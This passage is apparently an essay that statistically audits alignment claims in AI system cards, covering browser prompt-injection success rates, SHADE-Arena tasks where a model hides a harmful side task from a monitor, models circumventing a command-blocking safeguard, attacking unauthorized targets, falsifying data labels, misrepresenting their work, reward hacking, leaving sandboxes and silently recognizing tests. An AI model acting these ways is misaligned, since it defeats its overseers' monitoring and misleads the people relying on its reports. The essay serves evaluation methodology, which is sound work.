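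The count for Opus 4.8 matches the 62.8% in its own card, so these are probably the same attacks that testers developed against Opus 4.7. Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 was the target, which makes this comparison fairer than the earlier one between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In that earlier comparison, attacks succeeded in about 101 environments against Opus 4.7 and 81 against Opus 4.8, with a p-value of about 0.01.

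In the same table, the size of the difference depends on whether we count attempts or environments. Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 its strongest model in this test because 0.93% of attempts against it succeeded (12 of 1,290), compared with 3.70% against Opus 5 (about 48 of 1,290). If the attempts were independent, the p-value would be a few in a million. But attackers succeeded at least once in 9 of 129 environments against Sonnet 5 and 11 of 129 against Opus 5, a negligible difference.

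Opus 5's 48 successes came from 11 environments, an average of more than four in each, so they cluster heavily. Clustered standard errors depend on how the successes were divided among the environments, which the card doesn't report. The p-value is about 0.01 if they were spread as evenly as possible and about 0.08 if they were as concentrated as possible. Sonnet 5 may well be harder to fool repeatedly, but the published figures aren't enough to establish that.

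Safeguards nearly eliminate the differences between the two models. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, attackers succeeded once in 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 and never against Opus 5. One success versus none can't be statistically significant, so an improvement with safeguards on is unproven, even though the model itself is much improved.

SHADE-Arena tests a related ability. The model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and must complete both without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 succeeded in roughly 4–5% of attempts, "moderately above previous Opus models", and notes that the successes were concentrated in a few of the 24 tasks. A model that always succeeded on one task and never on the others would have a rate of 4.2%. Anthropic computes its error bars by resampling the attempts within tasks, so they cover uncertainty about the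 success rate on these 24 tasks but not on similar ones, and can't establish whether Opus 5 is stealthier in general.

### GPT-6 Astra's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's flagship model with the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the alignment results are percentages without sample sizes, but readers can work out a minimum sample size from a small percentage. A rate of 0.3% requires at least 286 runs, because one incident in 285 would round to 0.4%.

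Auto-Review is a safeguard in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a second model blocks commands it considers unsafe. In the test of this safeguard, each run started just after a block. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, and exploited gaps in the setup in 0.3%. Astra never tried. The 0.3% figure implies at least 286 runs for Sol, and therefore at least 13 attempts. If Astra had as many runs, the p-value is at most 0.0002, and the 95% upper bound on Astra's rate is about 1%.

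OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test later in September, when it added results for two smaller models. Sol's rate was 7.3% and Astra's was again zero. The second zero strengthens the claim considerably, so the difference between the models survives correction. The increase in Sol's rate from 5% to 7.3% has a p-value of about 0.3 if each test had 300 runs, so it could come from chance as easily as from the update.

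In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target they were not authorized to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and in 59.6% on an updated version of the test, while Astra never did on either version. Astra legitimately solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, which implies at least 75 runs, so the upper bound on its attack rate is 4% or lower.

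Chance can't explain such a difference, so the result is very strong evidence about the two planted services in the test. It is much weaker evidence about unauthorized attacks in general, and OpenAI warns that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks.

Two other large differences would be convincing even with few runs. Sol looked for a way around access errors and similar warnings in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This difference would remain significant after correction with about 50 runs per model, even with a design effect of 2. In a simulated message board that urged the model to leak information or approve illicit access, Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI repeatedly revised this board to elicit the behavior. If it based those revisions on Sol's responses, the comparison favors Astra, just as testing two models on a list of the older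 one's failures favors the newer one.

In simulated office work, the improvement depends on whether the model has a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation. Without the policy, Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. With it, as users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The card's smaller percentages imply at least 286 runs per model, so the first difference remains significant after correction. The second has a p-value of 0.01 or lower if the runs are independent, but a design effect of 2 could raise it above 0.05.

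Ratios are much less informative without counts. OpenAI reports that Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as Astra, and was ten times as likely to fail to admit that a search tool was missing. If both models had the same number of runs, a fourfold ratio could mean 4 incidents against 1 (p = 0.38) or 400 against 100. A tenfold ratio requires at least about 10 incidents against 1, so its p-value is at most about 0.01. The search result is therefore statistically significant, at least as a single test, but the coding result can't be judged from the ratio alone.

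Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The confidence intervals are 0.10% to 0.27% and 27% to 46%. The difference remains significant after any correction, but 10,000 runs of one task can't show how often Astra would falsify data in another.

### Half as many serious flags in replayed work

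The most informative comparison in the Astra card extends OpenAI's replay method for ChatGPT conversations to coding work. OpenAI had both models produce the final turn of each of 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

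Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received 73. If each of the 107 flags were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0002. Astra's rate is lower than Sol's by 29% to 70% (95% confidence interval). Both models continued the same tasks, so McNemar's test could also be used. Its p-value would be smaller the more tasks were flagged for both models, and at most about 0.0002.

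Tasks from the same employee or project may resemble each other, which would increase the variance of the estimated difference. The p-value stays below 0.05 unless the design effect, the factor by which the variance increases, exceeds about 3.7. With a design effect of 2, the p-value is about 0.008, which remains significant after Holm's correction for the card's eight main alignment comparisons because most of the others have smaller p-values.

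Uneven detection by the monitor is a greater concern than chance. OpenAI determined misalignment by judging the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehavior only 47% as often as Sol's, the true rates would be equal. At two thirds as often, Astra's corrected count would be about 51 and the difference would be borderline. A detection gap that large seems unlikely for serious flags, because OpenAI's examples of them involve visible actions, such as changing a deployment safeguard. Ruling it out would still require checking unflagged runs from both models.

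Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, a difference that would remain statistically significant with a design effect of 100. However, flags for searching for credentials were more frequent for Astra, and OpenAI's text doesn't include counts for that increase.

When OpenAI replayed 50,319 tasks with the smaller GPT-6 Sol, that model received 42 serious flags, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference OpenAI describes as approximately 36% fewer. The p-value is 0.03, and the interval runs from 5% to 58% fewer. The difference is significant only as a single test, without correction for multiple comparisons, and it would lose significance if the variance were about 1.4 times what the test assumes (a design effect of 1.4). Flags for exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) increased.

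### More recent models and other developers

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarizes its main findings. Both new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also changed how readily the models refuse high-risk requests after finding them easier to jailbreak. The summary gives the direction of differences but no counts, so it can't establish either the similarity or the regression.

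Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve. That is a plausible reason not to be reassured by a flat score, but we can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI is losing ground. Calling the scores "similar" would be informative if OpenAI had set a non-inferiority margin and shown that the increase was below it.

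In the sandbox results described earlier for Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5.2's fall from 21% to 3.1% holds up under any correction, but its 0.2-point lead over Opus 5.5 is indistinguishable from noise. Many other conclusions in a system card are never expressed as a rate that can be tested. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment from Mythos 5.2 remains low, but describes small changes in such risk assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes".

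Gray Swan, a security company that tests models from many developers, measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Reward hacking is when a model pursues a high score without doing the assigned task. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

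With 25 scenarios, one scenario that a model always fails adds 4 percentage points to its rate. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models is smaller than that, so it can't be judged without the results for each scenario. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok is large enough to judge without them. Even if every scenario always had the same outcome for a given model, Grok would have failed about 13 scenarios and GPT-6.2 Astra none, a difference with a p-value of about 0.00003.

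### The verdicts

The table collects the main claims. "Assumed" marks a sample size that the source doesn't state.

| Claim | Counts or sample size | 95% interval | Test result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 continues sabotage less than Opus 4.8 | 2 and 12 in 1,482 runs each (assumed for Opus 4.8) | 25% to 98% lower | p = 0.013, or about 0.06 with a design effect of 2 | Survives only as a single test |
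| Opus 5 continues sabotage less than Mythos 5 | 2 and about 202 in 1,482 runs each (assumed for Mythos 5) | 12 to 15 points lower | p < 0.00001 | Survives correction |
| Mythos 5 continues sabotage more than Mythos Preview | About 202 and 25 in 1,482 runs each (assumed) | 5 to 13 times as often | p < 0.00001 | Survives correction |
| Opus 5 partly refuses safety research about as often as older models | 11.1%, against 7.2% to 18.1%; runs not stated | Can't be calculated | Depends on the number of runs | Cannot be judged |
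| Opus 5 uses tools less recklessly than older models | About 3,200 investigations each; average scores only | Separate bars on a chart | No counts or p-values | Cannot be judged as a rate |
| Opus 4.8 resists browser attacks better than Opus 4.7 | 81 and about 101 of 129 environments breached | 4 to 26 points lower | p ≈ 0.01, with attacks designed for Opus 4.7 | Survives only as a single test |
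| Opus 5 resists browser attacks better than Opus 4.8 | 11 and 81 of 129 environments breached | 44 to 63 points lower | p < 0.00001 | Survives correction |
| Sonnet 5 resists browser attacks better than Opus 5 | 12 and about 48 successes in 1,290 attempts | Depends on clustering | p between about 0.01 and 0.08 | Cannot be judged |
| Astra evades Auto-Review less than GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% and 5%, then 0% and 7.3%; at least 286 runs each (assumed for Astra) | Astra at most about 1% | p ≤ 0.0002 in each test | Survives correction |
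| Astra attacks the planted target less than GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% and 55.4%; at least 75 runs for Astra | Astra at most about 4% | p < 0.00001 | Survives correction, for two planted services |
| Astra misrepresents coding work less than GPT-5.6 Sol | Fourfold ratio | Can't be calculated | p could be 0.38 or close to zero | Cannot be judged |
| Astra falsifies data less than GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 in 10,000 and 36 in 100 | 0.10% to 0.27%, and 27% to 46% | p < 0.00001 | Survives correction, for one task |
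| Astra receives fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 and 73 in 54,218 tasks | 29% to 70% lower | p = 0.0002 | Survives correction |
| GPT-6 Sol receives fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 and 66 in 50,319 tasks | 5% to 58% lower | p = 0.03 | Survives only as a single test |
| Mythos 5.2 leaves the sandbox less than Mythos 5.1 | 3.1% and 21% of about 1,800 scenarios | 16 to 20 points lower | p < 0.00001 | Survives correction |
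| Mythos 5.2 leaves the sandbox less than Opus 5.5 | 3.1% and 3.3% of about 1,800 scenarios | 1.4 points lower to 1.0 higher | p ≈ 0.75 | Indistinguishable from noise |

### Models that recognize the test

None of these intervals accounts for a model behaving better because it recognizes a test. The UK AI Security Institute states this limitation in its findings on Opus 5. When asked to pick which of two transcripts came from real use, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% (Opus 4.7) to 88% (Mythos 5) for the four older models. Opus 5 rarely raised the possibility that it was being tested unless prompted. It did so in 9.8% of runs in the ordinary version of the sabotage test and 2.8% in the version where sabotage was already under way.

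A model might also recognize a test without mentioning it. The institute cites evidence that models can do this to some extent, and says it therefore can't be confident that good results represent behavior in real use.

We can estimate how often Opus 5 would have to recognize tests silently to explain the results. The estimate assumes that Opus 5 never continues sabotage when it recognizes a test, that it otherwise does so as often as Opus 4.8, and that Opus 4.8 never recognizes one. Opus 5 would then have to recognize about 83% of the tests to bring its rate down from 0.8% to 0.13%. To explain the gap to Mythos 5 in the same way, it would have to recognize about 99%. Silent recognition is therefore a less likely explanation for the larger difference, although the model's 95% accuracy when asked directly suggests that even high figures can't be ruled out.

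Awareness of being evaluated could also explain why Astra had fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's replayed Codex tasks. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This rules out awareness expressed in the reasoning as the main explanation, but not awareness that the models left unstated.

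In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain the difference between Apollo's figures of 17 in 10,000 and 36 in 100. Even so, Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness of being evaluated and the short testing period, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either for or against Astra's alignment.

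The intervals also don't account for changes in the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, for example by slipping malicious code into an outside software project. When the rules more explicitly excluded internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. This change in the instructions reduced the rate about thirtyfold, a larger change than most of the differences between generations in the table. The findings in OpenAI's card cover only Astra, so they don't show whether this behavior has become more or less common since GPT-5.6 Sol.

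### How developers report their comparisons

No developer here reports all its results in the same way. Anthropic gives counts for browser attacks and prints the institute's count for Opus 5, but reports its broadest audit as averages. It also writes that Opus 5 lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Anthropic gives the sample size for MASK, 904, which helps readers judge what "slightly" could mean. If the models lied about 5% of the time, an unpaired test could detect a difference between two of them only if it was about 2 points or more.

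OpenAI gives exact counts for the rarest behavior in the Astra card, where readers need them most, and mostly percentages or ratios elsewhere. It also publishes intervals for its test of known jailbreaks. But it generated those attacks by instructing other models to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that the older models are therefore expected to score lower. Half of the attacks came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, which tests whether the new defenses generalize, but Astra still has the advantage of facing attacks developed against earlier models.

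OpenAI's dated list of changes to its card shows a kind of error that confidence intervals don't account for. On September 22, OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on a health test because the original evaluation had been set up incorrectly. It had earlier removed a chart comparing models' reasoning about how they would be graded, to reduce confusion, and added a warning that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability. Scores for older models can also change between cards because OpenAI may test later versions of them.

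Repeating the same tests at each release makes trends easier to follow. The Auto-Review and warning tests appear again in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October 7 update, and in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. When OpenAI revised some of its tests in September, it reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new versions, which kept the comparison fair.

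Developers do report some regressions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists among its most important findings that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for disclosing individual cases of misalignment, with six reports from the preceding six months. Such reports can reveal behavior that no test covered, but they can't show whether it has become more common without the number of runs in which it could have happened.
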